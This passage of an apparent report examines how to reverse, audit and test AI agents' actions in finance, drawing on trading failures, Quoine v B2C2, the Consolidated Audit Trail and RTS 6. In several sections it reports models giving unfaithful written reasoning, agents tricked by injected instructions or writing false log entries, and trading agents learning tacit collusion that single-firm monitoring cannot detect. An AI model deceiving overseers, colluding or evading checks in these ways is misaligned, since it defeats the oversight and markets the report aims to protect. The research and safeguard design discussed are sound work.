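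The 2010 rules gave exchanges some extra freedom to cancel trades after a technical failure, but only if the failure was in an exchange's own system rather than a trader's software. This was harsh on Knight but reasonable towards everyone else. Most of the firms on the other side had traded in good faith at fairly ordinary prices, and many had probably made further trades that relied on the first ones. A firm that could cancel its losing trades whenever its software failed would also have less reason to test that software.

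Most failures of AI agents will probably be more like Knight's than like the one-cent trades of 2010. When an agent buys the wrong product at a normal price, the seller cannot tell that it has made a mistake.

### Settlement finality

Exchanges could cancel trades on the evening of 6 May 2010 partly because no shares or money had yet changed hands. At the time, US share trades settled after three business days, so trades made that Thursday were due to settle the following Tuesday, and cancelling one before then meant deleting an instruction to deliver.

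Settlement finality is the point after which a completed transaction can no longer be reversed. Past that point, undoing a trade requires a new transfer in the opposite direction, and the recipient may refuse or may have spent the money. Delaying settlement leaves more time to cancel a trade, but either side may fail before it delivers, so clearing houses collect collateral to cover that risk. US markets shortened the wait to one business day in 2024, and many crypto exchanges settle immediately.

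### Quoine v B2C2

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal ruled against an exchange that had settled trades instantly and then reversed them. Computer programs had made the 13 trades with each other on 19 April 2017.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market maker. Six days earlier it had changed some passwords but forgotten to update its market-making program, which then stopped placing new orders in the ether-bitcoin market. The order book slowly emptied. Quoine's system then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

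The best price came from B2C2, another market maker. Its software needed a price even if the order book was empty, so its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 received 3,092.5 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. The next day Quoine noticed the trades and reversed them.

Under Quoine's terms of use, a filled order was irreversible. Quoine stated in a separate risk statement on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that it had not given users enough notice to make this part of the contract. The court ruled four to one that Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2. In 2010, US exchanges had cancelled trades against placeholder quotes much like Boonen's fallback price. The main legal difference was that their rules already allowed such cancellations.

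Quoine also argued that the trades were invalid because the customers had made a mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

The court had to decide whose knowledge counted, because a program has no knowledge in the legal sense. Both programs were deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output, and the court looked at what the programmer knew from writing the program until the trade. It asked whether Boonen had written the fallback price knowing that only a mistaken trader would accept it, and had meant to exploit that. It found that Boonen mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened.

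The majority also held that the customers were mistaken about the circumstances of the trades, not their terms, so the mistake was not grounds for cancelling them. The customers had wrongly assumed that Quoine's platform would work properly, but both programs had traded at exactly the prices their instructions produced.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Boonen himself emailed Quoine the next morning with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords" and would have let Quoine undo the trades, as long as this harmed no third party. His test is easier to apply to an absurd price, but it would leave traders less sure which of their contracts will hold.

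The majority's test is hard to apply to AI agents. A language model can give different answers to the same request, and nobody writes its prices in advance. The model provider usually knows nothing about the particular deal, and the deployer may have written only "get a good price". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on mistake in Singapore law, discusses systems of this kind that work without human involvement. The trial judge in Quoine expected the law to develop once a computer could be said to have "a mind of its own".

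The ruling also counts knowledge gained after programming, and this part does carry over to AI agents. A deployer who sees its agent profiting from someone else's error and lets it continue could lose the contracts the agent makes after that. This might encourage deployers not to monitor their agents, although the court treats deliberately ignoring the obvious as actual knowledge.

### Which actions can anyone undo?

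Trades are unusually easy to undo because they exchange standard assets between known accounts. It helps to sort agents' actions into three classes. An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state with little effort or expense. It is compensable if nobody can restore the earlier state but a payment or a further action can make up for most of the harm. It is irreversible if neither is possible.

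| Action | Usual class | Remedy | When the remedy fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment | Reversible | The customer disputes it and the bank returns the money | After the deadline, which for billing errors on US credit cards is 60 days from the statement |
| Stablecoin transfer | Compensable at best | The recipient sends it back, or the issuer freezes the tokens | Once the recipient has swapped them for something else, perhaps within minutes |
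| Sent message | Compensable | The platform deletes it, or the sender corrects it | Once somebody has acted on it |
| Disclosed secret | Irreversible | None for a trade secret or medical record, though a password can be replaced | As soon as someone copies it |
| Deleted data | Reversible with a backup, otherwise irreversible | Restore the backup | Once newer backups have overwritten it |
| Shipped good | Compensable | Recall or return it and pay the freight | Once the customer has used it |

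How easily an action can be undone depends on how much time has passed and who else is involved, as much as on the action itself. B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin from the trades on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed them. Undoing that reversal was also difficult, because bitcoin had risen so much by the time of the trial that the judge refused to order Quoine to return the coins and left B2C2 to claim damages.

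Software for undoing agents' work mostly covers the agent's own environment. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's working context and environment to an earlier checkpoint, and keeps a memory of the failed attempt so the agent can do better the second time. This can help with a broken file, but it cannot recover money paid to a supplier. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* proposes that rollback also cover outside effects, and describes it as the most demanding of its six ways to interrupt an agent.

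Few systems attempt either kind. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works (about 6%), and that figure combines three different operations. Two standard tests of agents, AppWorld and τ-bench, check whether an action was correct but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one, so developers get no credit on these tests for making that possible.

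### Reversal by collective decision

Even a ledger designed to be permanent can be changed if enough of the people who run it agree. The DAO was an investment fund run by smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, and in 2016 it held roughly a seventh of all ether. That June an attacker made its code pay out the same withdrawal repeatedly and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million.

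The DAO's code kept withdrawn money in a separate account for about four weeks before anyone could spend it. During that time, Ethereum's developers and users debated what to do. On 20 July most of the computers that maintain the blockchain switched to new software, a change to the shared rules called a hard fork. This moved the fund's ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it.

A minority refused and kept running the old software. Their ledger still exists as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the coins. The reversal returned investors' money but split the community, and it showed that a majority could rewrite the ledger.

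Collective reversal has also been hard to repeat. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled code that many digital wallets relied on, freezing more than 500,000 ether. A proposal to restore the money failed. Collective reversal seems to require a very large loss, money that stays in place for weeks, and broad agreement that the loss was wrong. Ordinary mistakes by agents will rarely meet any of these conditions.

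### How quickly recovery gets harder

Misdirected money becomes harder to recover as recipients pass it on. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of the money still recoverable becomes unrecoverable each hour. After *t* hours the recoverable share is 0.7^*t*, which halves about every two hours and is about 12% after six. The true rate will differ widely between card payments and stablecoin transfers.

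Now suppose the payment system holds each payment for four hours before the recipient can use it. The decline then starts four hours later.

| Time until someone acts | Recoverable without a hold | Recoverable with a four-hour hold |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 84% | 100% |
| 2 hours | 49% | 100% |
| 6 hours | 12% | 49% |
| 24 hours | 0.02% | 0.08% |

In this example, a four-hour hold helps as much as noticing the error four hours sooner. But if nobody notices the error for a day, the hold makes almost no difference. The four-week lock on the DAO's money helped because people noticed the theft while it was happening.

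### What it would cost to make agents' actions undoable

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes shared rollback infrastructure, which would include tools for voiding an agent's actions and a standard way to request that an action be voided. A bank could reverse payments made by a hijacked agent, and the operator of a messaging channel could withdraw a message that was infecting other agents. Two deployers could also agree to void a deal if an independent monitor finds that one agent tricked the other into ignoring its instructions. Deployers might then let their agents deal with strangers more freely.

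Merchants would bear much of the cost of undoing orders. If customers' agents can cancel at unpredictable rates, a shop does not know how much stock to buy. Somebody also has to judge each request to cancel, which takes staff or computing power.

Easy reversal can make deployers careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 purchases, 20 of them wrong, and each wrong one costs $100. Checking them all costs $1,000 and saves $2,000, so the deployer checks. If the deployer can reverse purchases for free, checking saves it nothing, and others bear the $2,000 loss. Chan and colleagues suggest insurance terms as a remedy. If the deployer had to pay the first $60 of each reversal, checking would save it $1,200, more than the $1,000 that checking costs.

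Escrow avoids the need to recover money, because a third party holds the payment until the work is done. Private firms already offer it, and a smart contract can do the same when a program can verify the result, such as whether code passes its tests. Chan and colleagues point out that smart contracts are unsuitable without a reliable digital source for the facts, as in a dispute over the condition of a building. Escrow also ties up money. An agent that does 100 jobs a day at $50 each and waits two days for payment always has $10,000 outstanding. If it hires other agents, it has to pay them from its own funds or make them wait too. Both sides also have to trust whoever holds the money.

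A delay before a transaction becomes final works without a third party judging the result. Unlike the delay that Reid and colleagues propose, it lets the transaction go ahead but allows it to be cancelled until the delay ends. Honest recipients would have to wait for their money, and some would refuse to ship goods until then. A payment system could make fewer recipients wait by holding only large payments or payments to new recipients, though a hijacked agent could then split one large payment into many small ones.

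When nobody can undo an action, the remaining option is to limit it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which covers agents that change their own set-up, recommends identifying irreversible side effects before a new version goes live and controlling them more strictly. A cap makes the worst case easy to calculate. If an agent can send at most $1,000 an hour in irreversible payments and someone notices a fault within six hours, the loss cannot exceed $6,000. If 400 agents share the fault, the loss could reach $2.4 million, so a payment network might also need to cap the total.

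Caps slow down legitimate work, especially in emergencies, when an agent may have good reason to spend a lot. They also do little to protect secrets, since disclosing a customer database once is enough to do the harm. To protect such data, a deployer would have to require a person's approval for disclosures or keep the data away from the agent.

Finally, someone has to decide which actions count as mistakes. The UK Treasury plans to consult on how payment rules should adapt to agents, according to Breeden. The exchanges' improvised 60% cut-off suggests that these rules should include a threshold published in advance, and Quoine's defeat suggests that the contract every user accepts should include the power to reverse transactions. A harder question, raised by Knight's case, is whether a deployer can ever undo a deal because its own agent was at fault and, if not, who pays.

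A percentage threshold also needs a reference price, which most jobs that agents do for one another lack. The rule could instead compare a deal with the limits the deployer set. If an agent had to show the seller a signed authorisation to spend up to $500 on office chairs, the seller could see that a $5,000 order was an error, and a payment network could cancel it without judging what the chairs were worth. A $400 order for the wrong chairs would stand because it was within the spending limit. Deployers would give up some privacy, and a seller who can see the $500 limit has little reason to ask for less.

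## Records for reconstructing what agents did

Nobody can decide whether a deal was a mistake, or whose, without knowing how it came about. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of who did what, detailed enough to reconstruct an event afterwards. Live monitoring is meant to catch trouble as it happens, while investigators use an audit trail later to find the cause, assign responsibility and correct the rule that failed.

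### Five months to rebuild one afternoon

After the crash of 6 May 2010, investigators wanted to know whether buyers had disappeared first from the futures market or from the stock market, so they had to rebuild the order books of both.

The E-mini traded on a single platform, and CFTC staff had analysed its full order book by early July. SEC staff needed nearly five months to analyse trading in shares, which took place on many exchanges, according to the SEC's account in the Federal Register (2012). They combined more than 5.3 billion records from four exchanges but covered only about 90% of the day's orders and trades. Those records were enough to show that buyers had disappeared from the E-mini first.

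Staff had trouble removing duplicate orders and putting events from different sources in the right sequence. The CFTC and SEC noted in their preliminary report that trades took microseconds, but data about them were not collected in a standardised or fully automated way. Customers were also hard to trace because the exchanges' records usually identified only the broker. Brokers could supply customers' names, but generally with the date of each trade and not the time, and one customer could appear under different names at different brokers.

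### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Three weeks after the crash, the SEC proposed a single database of orders for the whole market (Gensler, 2023). The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan for the database, called the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), in 2016. The exchanges reported that the system was complete in July 2024, 14 years after the crash.

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) covers US shares and options. Brokers and exchanges report each time they receive, pass on, change, cancel or execute an order. If an order goes from one broker to another and then to an exchange, each reports it under its own identifier. The CAT links these identifiers and gives the whole chain one number. A separate code identifies the customer across all brokers.

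Clocks also have to agree. Exchanges must keep theirs within 100 microseconds of official US time, according to WatersTechnology's *Clock Synchronization for CAT Plan Still Lacking, Sources Say*. Under a new SEC proposal, most clocks at financial firms would have to be within 50 milliseconds, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Two clocks that are each off by up to 50 milliseconds can differ by as much as 100, so timestamps alone cannot establish the order of events less than 100 milliseconds apart. Language models usually take longer than that to respond, so the proposed standard would probably be precise enough to order most agents' decisions.

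The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) has cost far more than planned. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) compares a 2016 estimate of $55.8 million a year with budgets of $248 million for 2025 and $156 million for 2026. One reason is that the CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024, while the plan expected about 14.6 trillion records a year. At that volume, the 2025 budget works out to only about $1.60 per million events. Some of the recent savings come from keeping data for less time and processing less of it, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026).

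The other dispute is about privacy. The head of the American Securities Association, an industry group that has sued over the CAT's funding, called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". The SEC gave way, dropping the requirement to collect social security numbers in 2020 and most names and addresses in 2025. In January 2026 it let the exchanges delete the personal data they already had. Regulators can still follow one customer's trades across brokers through the code, but they have to ask a broker for the customer's name.

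On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) from the exchanges and pay for it with money from Congress (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Brokers and exchanges would keep reporting much the same data. The advocacy group Better Markets wants the SEC to secure the money before it takes control (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026, *Watchdog urges SEC to secure funding before taking control of trade-tracking system*). The public can comment on the proposal until 25 January 2027.

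### What a record of agents' work must add

A record of an AI agent's actions needs more fields than a record of a stock order. A stock order is a short, standard message, while an agent acts on instructions in ordinary language and on whatever it reads while working.

| What to record | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|
| Agent and owner | Which agent acted, and which person or firm answers for it |
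| Model version | Whether an update changed its behavior, and which other agents may share the fault |
| Instructions | What the deployer asked for and what it ruled out |
| Inputs read | Whether a false document or a hidden instruction misled the agent |
| Tool calls | What the agent did, such as a payment, and what came back |
| Chain of delegation | Who asked for each step, and with what authority |

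The last field is lost most often. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes systems in which every agent involved has a valid identity, yet nobody can trace the final action back to the person who requested it. It cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems. Many of the others can presumably do so in some of their systems. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing agents, warns against logs that reduce several agents' work to "the agent decided X", because the reader cannot tell whether the decision was delegated or autonomous.

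### A purchase that nobody can trace

Suppose a bakery's agent, A, sends two requests to B, the coordinating agent of a purchasing service. One is for food-grade citric acid for baking, and the other is for citric acid to clean the boilers. B gives one task to C, the service's buying agent, and C places an order with D, a chemical supplier's sales agent. Industrial-grade acid arrives. The bakery uses it in bread and has to destroy $80,000 of stock.

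| Record | Firm | Request | Parent task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-17 | Bakery | 500 kg of citric acid, food grade, lowest price | Kitchen manager's request |
| A-18 | Bakery | 500 kg of citric acid for cleaning, lowest price | Maintenance manager's request |
| B-402 | Purchasing service | 500 kg of citric acid, lowest price | *Blank* |
| C-988 | Purchasing service | Buy 500 kg, industrial grade | B-402 |
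| D-31 | Supplier | Ship 500 kg, industrial grade | C-988 |

An investigator can trace the delivery from D-31 to C-988 to B-402, but no further. The wording of B-402 fits both A-17 and A-18. If B-402 came from A-17, B dropped the words "food grade", and the purchasing service is responsible for the loss and has to fix how B passes on tasks. If it came from A-18, the service did what the bakery asked, and the bakery's own staff put cleaning acid into the bread. Timestamps and agent identities don't help, because A sent both requests together.

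The sample log format in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) would prevent this because it has fields for the parent task and the whole job. But it has no field for the model version, the text of the instructions or the material the agent read. With "A-17" filled in, the investigator would know that B lost the two words but not why. The service might have switched to a new model that week, or B might have had standing instructions to shorten every request.

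### Running the decision again

Investigators can often repeat a failure in ordinary software by giving the program the same input. For example, the mutual fund's 9% rule would produce the same orders from the same trading volumes. But a language model usually picks each word at random from a set of likely ones, so the same request can lead to a different decision.

If B drops "food grade" from 2% of such requests, a single replay has a 98% chance of showing B working correctly, which would prove nothing about what it did for the bakery. The investigator would have to run the request 149 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, since 0.98^149 is just under 5%. Only a record made at the time can establish what happened on one occasion. Replay is still useful for measuring how often the error occurs, which the service needs to know to decide whether its fix has worked.

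Rerunning an agent to reconstruct what it did takes preparation. The investigator needs the same model version, which the provider may have withdrawn. The investigator also needs saved copies of the pages and replies the agent received, because websites change and other agents may answer differently the second time.

### The agent's own explanation

A log can store the reasoning that many agents write out before they act, but the stated reasons may not be the real ones. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

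Investigators can partly check an agent's stated reason by replaying the request. If B explained that it left out the grade to get the lowest price, the investigator can remove "lowest price" from the request and run it several hundred times. If B still leaves out the grade about as often, price was probably not the reason. Stored reasoning is still worth keeping because it provides explanations to test.

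### Logs that do not match

The bakery, the purchasing service and the supplier each keep their own log, and separate logs rarely match perfectly. Stock brokers' records had mismatches even though the brokers had to use a common format. In an earlier audit trail run by FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, about 0.5% of each day's reported events stayed unmatched in the winter of 2011–12, according to the Federal Register. Over a longer period the share was more than twice as high. For example, one broker would report passing on an order that the next never reported receiving, and neither firm had to correct the mismatch.

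Small error rates add up along a chain of events. If each event independently had a 0.5% chance of being unmatched, a chain of 20 would have at least one gap about 10% of the time. Agents' logs will probably have more unmatched events for now, because their deployers have no common log format or regulator. In May 2026 engineers submitted an early draft of a common architecture for auditing delegation between agents to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) lists the draft as work in progress.

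### Records that reveal too much

A full record of an agent's inputs could contain private emails, medical files and trade secrets, far more than the names and addresses that caused the dispute over the CAT. The CAT's eventual compromise may suit agents too. A shared record could contain only codes for agents and owners, task numbers and the links between them, while each firm kept the text of its own instructions and inputs and released it only when an investigator with proper authority asked for it.

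That would have been enough to trace the bakery's purchase to A-17 or A-18, but it would slow investigations. Brokers could take days or weeks to answer the SEC's requests for customer data. A firm that expects blame also has a reason to get rid of its records.

### Identifiers for agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session with one user. An instance's ID could link to information such as safety documents, past incidents, and the other instances that it created or that created it. Existing identifiers are too coarse for this. A user account covers all of a user's agents together, and an access key for one service usually can't be used to identify what the same agent does on another.

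Chan and colleagues give an example in which an agent uses different deployers to create several other agents that make fraudulent phone calls. The phone company stores each calling agent's ID, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably trace them through internet addresses too, so the IDs might only save time.

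People can also evade the ID scheme. A user can run an agent without a deployer, lend an ID to someone else, or break the link between two instances by copying text from one to the other by hand. If IDs are easy to forge, an innocent person may be blamed, so Chan and colleagues do not want investigators to treat an ID as conclusive evidence. They recommend limited trials, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and would let services slow down agents without IDs rather than block them.

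In the bakery's case, the investigator needs a number for each task as well as an ID for each agent, because both requests could have gone to the same instance of B, and the ID would then not distinguish them.

### Ledgers that show tampering

Agents or their owners may alter a log after the event. A tamper-evident ledger reveals such changes using hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of text, and it changes if anyone edits the text. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so if someone changes an old entry, the hashes recorded after it no longer match.

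The owner of the log could still rewrite the whole chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) therefore proposes recording proof of the log's state on a blockchain, where the owner cannot change it. The proposal is intended partly for disputes between two organizations over whether an agent had permission to act, where a neutral party must check the record without trusting either side. Keeping such records appears to slow agents only slightly. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that checking each action before it happens, which also produces such records, added less than ten milliseconds.

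A ledger of this kind shows that nobody has changed an entry since it was written, but not that the entry was true or that the log is complete. It would have preserved the blank field in B-402. An agent that writes its own log can make false entries, so the ordinary software that carries out the agent's requests should write them instead.

### Logging duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that firms use to screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

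As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2027 to AI inside regulated products such as lifts. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Which date applies to a deployer depends on whether the proposal has become law.

Ordinary purchasing is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the bakery's case would probably fall outside these duties whenever they start. The Act also doesn't specify exactly what most logs must contain or require different firms' logs to match, so a deployer could comply fully and still leave the parent task blank.

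*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) reports that rules for vehicle software already require records that connect each step from end to end, but that agents in power systems, robotics and communications have no equivalent. It predicts that the first requirement covering several industries will come only after an incident. The CAT also came only after an incident, and it took 14 years even though the SEC already supervised the exchanges and brokers that had to report.

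## Testing and certifying agents that keep learning

Records help investigators after a failure, but testing can reveal a fault before anyone relies on the program. Finance has detailed testing rules, but regulators wrote them for software that changes only when somebody changes it, and many AI agents change on their own as they learn.

### What EU trading firms have to test

MiFID II is the EU's main law on trading in securities. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, spells out what MiFID II requires of firms that trade by algorithm. A firm has to:

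- test each algorithm away from the live market, to check that it does nothing unintended, does not contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in stressed conditions;
- run conformance tests, which check that the algorithm works properly with the exchange's matching system and reads its data correctly;
- set limits before release on the algorithm's orders and positions, and on how many securities and exchanges it trades;
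- review all its algorithms every year and stress-test its systems at twice the highest message count and trading volume of the previous six months;
- have a designated person review any material change in advance, and record who made it, who approved it and when;
- be able to cancel all its unfilled orders at once, a form of kill switch.

Rules like these would have required Knight Capital to retest Power Peg after moving its share counter in 2005, and the firm might have found the fault seven years before its loss.

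The mutual fund's 2010 program is a harder case because it would probably have passed a stress test at double volume. It responded to heavy volume by selling faster. A simulated thin market could have exposed the flaw, but only if the program's own sales affected prices and volume in the simulation, which they can't do in recorded data from an earlier crash.

### What supervisors said in 2025 and 2026

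Britain kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), covered ten firms that trade with their own money. Most had a clear definition of a material change, and some also looked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendors' simulation tests, and some did not understand well how the vendors had developed the algorithms. The review does not single out AI, but in it the FCA tells firms that their testing has to keep pace with technology.

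In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, issued non-binding guidance that applies the existing rules to AI. The guidance, *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behavior, risk profile or compliance with the rules. Examples include retraining a machine-learning component, replacing an outside provider and using an algorithm in a new market. ESMA also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

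A firm remains responsible for algorithms it buys and must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. The EU's AI Act does not currently class AI trading as high-risk, so RTS 6 is still the main source of testing duties.

### Five ways a tested agent can change

These rules assume that the program a firm tested is the one that later runs. An AI agent can break that assumption in at least five ways. The table applies ESMA's definition to each, although ESMA discusses only some of them.

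| What changes | Is it a material change? | Who would know |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers in a model that training adjusts | Yes, ESMA lists retraining | Whoever retrains the model |
| Memory the agent builds up from its work | Probably, if it can alter decisions | Perhaps nobody |
| The deployer's instructions | Yes, if they affect what the agent buys, when or at what price | The deployer |
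| The provider's model, updated without notice | Yes in effect, much like replacing a provider | The provider |
| The other agents it deals with | Probably not, because nobody has modified the agent | Perhaps nobody |

Retraining is the clearest case of a material change, but an agent that learns after every deal would need a new review after every deal. Memory raises the same difficulty, because a purchasing agent might note that a supplier shipped late and avoid it from then on, even though the agent's software has not changed. The European Commission counts databases that trading software depends on as part of the live system, so the rule on material changes arguably covers an agent's memory too. Nobody could review each note in advance, but a deployer could restrict what the agent may remember and test the agent with an empty memory, a full one and one that contains false entries.

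Small edits to an agent's instructions can affect its behavior more than their size suggests. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of language-model trading agents, describes an experiment in which GPT-4 set prices for competing sellers. Minor changes to the wording of its instructions raised or lowered the prices.

A deployer can detect an unannounced model update by repeating the same test requests every day. Suppose an agent normally refuses a suspicious order in 90% of runs. If an update lowers that to 70%, a test of 100 runs will almost always reveal the drop, since chance alone rarely moves the result by more than six percentage points. A contract that fixes the model version, or requires notice of updates, would be more reliable.

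New counterparties are the hardest case because they can arrive without anyone doing something that would trigger a review. A bargaining agent might pass its tests against people and, a year later, deal mostly with other agents. ESMA's list includes a move to a new exchange but not a change in who trades on the current exchange.

### What 3,000 clean runs show

Even for an agent that never changes, a clean test record proves less than it may seem to. If an agent fails with probability *p* on each test, its chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent with *n* clean runs at 95% confidence:

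*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

After 3,000 clean runs, a tester can be 95% confident that an agent's failure rate is below 0.1%. At that rate, an agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day could still fail about ten times a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need three million clean runs. If each run takes ten minutes, 100 computers can finish 3,000 runs in five hours, but three million would take them about seven months. An agent that learns daily would change long before those runs finished, so it could never be certified to the stricter standard.

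The tests also have to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 100 scenarios, each reworded 30 times, and the agent always handles every rewording of a scenario the same way. The runs then count as only 100 tests, and the bound rises to 3%.

Repeated attempts also weaken the result. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 runs. If a deployer submits 20 slightly different versions, all with that failure rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. A certifier therefore needs to know how many earlier versions failed.

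The bound no longer applies when the agent or its environment changes. The old runs may still be useful evidence about a slightly altered agent, but the formula no longer measures how strong that evidence is.

### Trading algorithms that learn to hold back

Testing agents one at a time can miss harm that only a group causes, such as the crashes in Wang and Saxena's simulated market.

Learned collusion is harder to see because each agent looks cautious. The simulations Goldstein described come from *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025). In each period, two algorithms learn the true value of an asset and choose how much to trade. Other traders place random orders, and a third group of investors responds only to the price. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the algorithms' orders and the random orders. If both algorithms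 trade heavily on good news, they push the price up and reduce their own profits. They earn more if both hold back, although either could gain for one period by trading more.

Each algorithm keeps a table of about 46,500 estimates, one for every combination of the last price, the last value, the current value and a possible order size. After each trade it updates one of them:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation).

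At first the algorithms mostly place orders at random, but over time they increasingly choose the order with the highest estimate. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions of each experiment and continued every session until neither algorithm had changed its strategy for a million periods. Sessions lasted between 20 million and 50 billion periods.

When there was little random trading, the algorithms earned about 10% more than competitors would. That is close to the maximum, because a perfect cartel of two such traders would earn only 12.5% more, according to Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*

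To find out what sustained the extra profit, Dou and colleagues forced one algorithm to trade more aggressively for a single period. It earned more in that period, but in the next both algorithms traded aggressively and earned less than usual. When the researchers hid past prices, so that neither algorithm could react to what the other had done, the extra profit disappeared.

When there was a lot of random trading, the other algorithm did not react to the forced trade at all, which fits Goldstein's explanation of "artificial stupidity". In both cases, the market became less liquid and prices reflected less information.

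A firm that tested one of these algorithms alone would see it trade cautiously, send no messages and stay within its limits. The firm's records would not help much either, because no single firm's records can show whether agents are colluding, as *AI Agent Observability in Finance* points out. Reading the agents' written reasoning is not enough, because in one experiment the survey describes, the model whose reasoning best matched its actions still kept prices above the competitive level.

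### Is it collusion, and could it happen in practice?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that these algorithms had no agreement or intent. The objection is more to the word than to the results, since the market is less liquid whatever the behavior is called.

A more substantial objection, from Tran and Yu, is that a cartel lasts only if its members punish anyone who cheats, and high profits alone don't show that they would. To test for this, they copy a running market, with the same future random draws, and force one agent to cheat in the copy. For example, two sellers might both charge $1.81 in the original, while one is forced to charge $1.63 in the copy. If the other seller also drops to $1.63 in the next period of the copy but stays at $1.81 in the original, it is responding to the cheating.

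In the test, Q-learning algorithms, the type Dou and colleagues used, punished cheating when they set prices for goods. When they traded an asset, they usually did not punish it, and the cheater gained. With little random trading they responded weakly, but cheating was still profitable. The two studies may conflict less than they appear to, because Dou and colleagues found punishment only where many investors responded to price alone, and Tran and Yu's standard trading market has no such investors.

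Hiding past prices can break up a cartel that depends on punishment, but it would do little about agents that keep prices high because they misread the market. Tran and Yu found that most language models were of the second kind. Of nine models that set prices without special training, only one punished cheating. Some of the others changed their pricing when the researchers merely multiplied the currency unit by ten.

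Agents may also lack the time to learn this behavior. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that Q-learning needs about a million periods to learn collusive pricing, or 114 years for a seller that changes its price every hour. Yang (2025), in a conference discussion of the trading study, asked whether firms really train algorithms for that long and whether market conditions stay the same for long enough.

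Dou and colleagues reply that firms train trading algorithms in simulated markets before using them. But the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites work in which collusion broke down once algorithms moved from training to the market. The survey also found little evidence that sellers widely use Q-learning to set prices.

Language models learn much faster. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two sellers running on the same language model took an average of 195 rounds to reach lasting collusion. Three sellers took 208 rounds and four took 542. Five sellers did not reach it within 1,000 rounds in any of ten runs. Slow learning is therefore weak protection against collusion by language-model agents, but having more competitors may work better.

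*Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) notes that researchers usually assess collusion once agents have effectively stopped learning. Agents that never stop learning might drift in and out of collusion, so the same test could give a different result a month later.

### Hall's proposals of 2024

In his May 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, drew on an early version of the study by Dou and colleagues. He suggested testing trading agents together in simulated markets and searching for inputs that make them misbehave. Firms would repeat the tests, because new learning can erase old training and other agents can influence what an agent learns. Hall also wanted firms to train agents on the regulators' rule book, and to check that an agent values following the rules and has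 not just learned to avoid getting caught.

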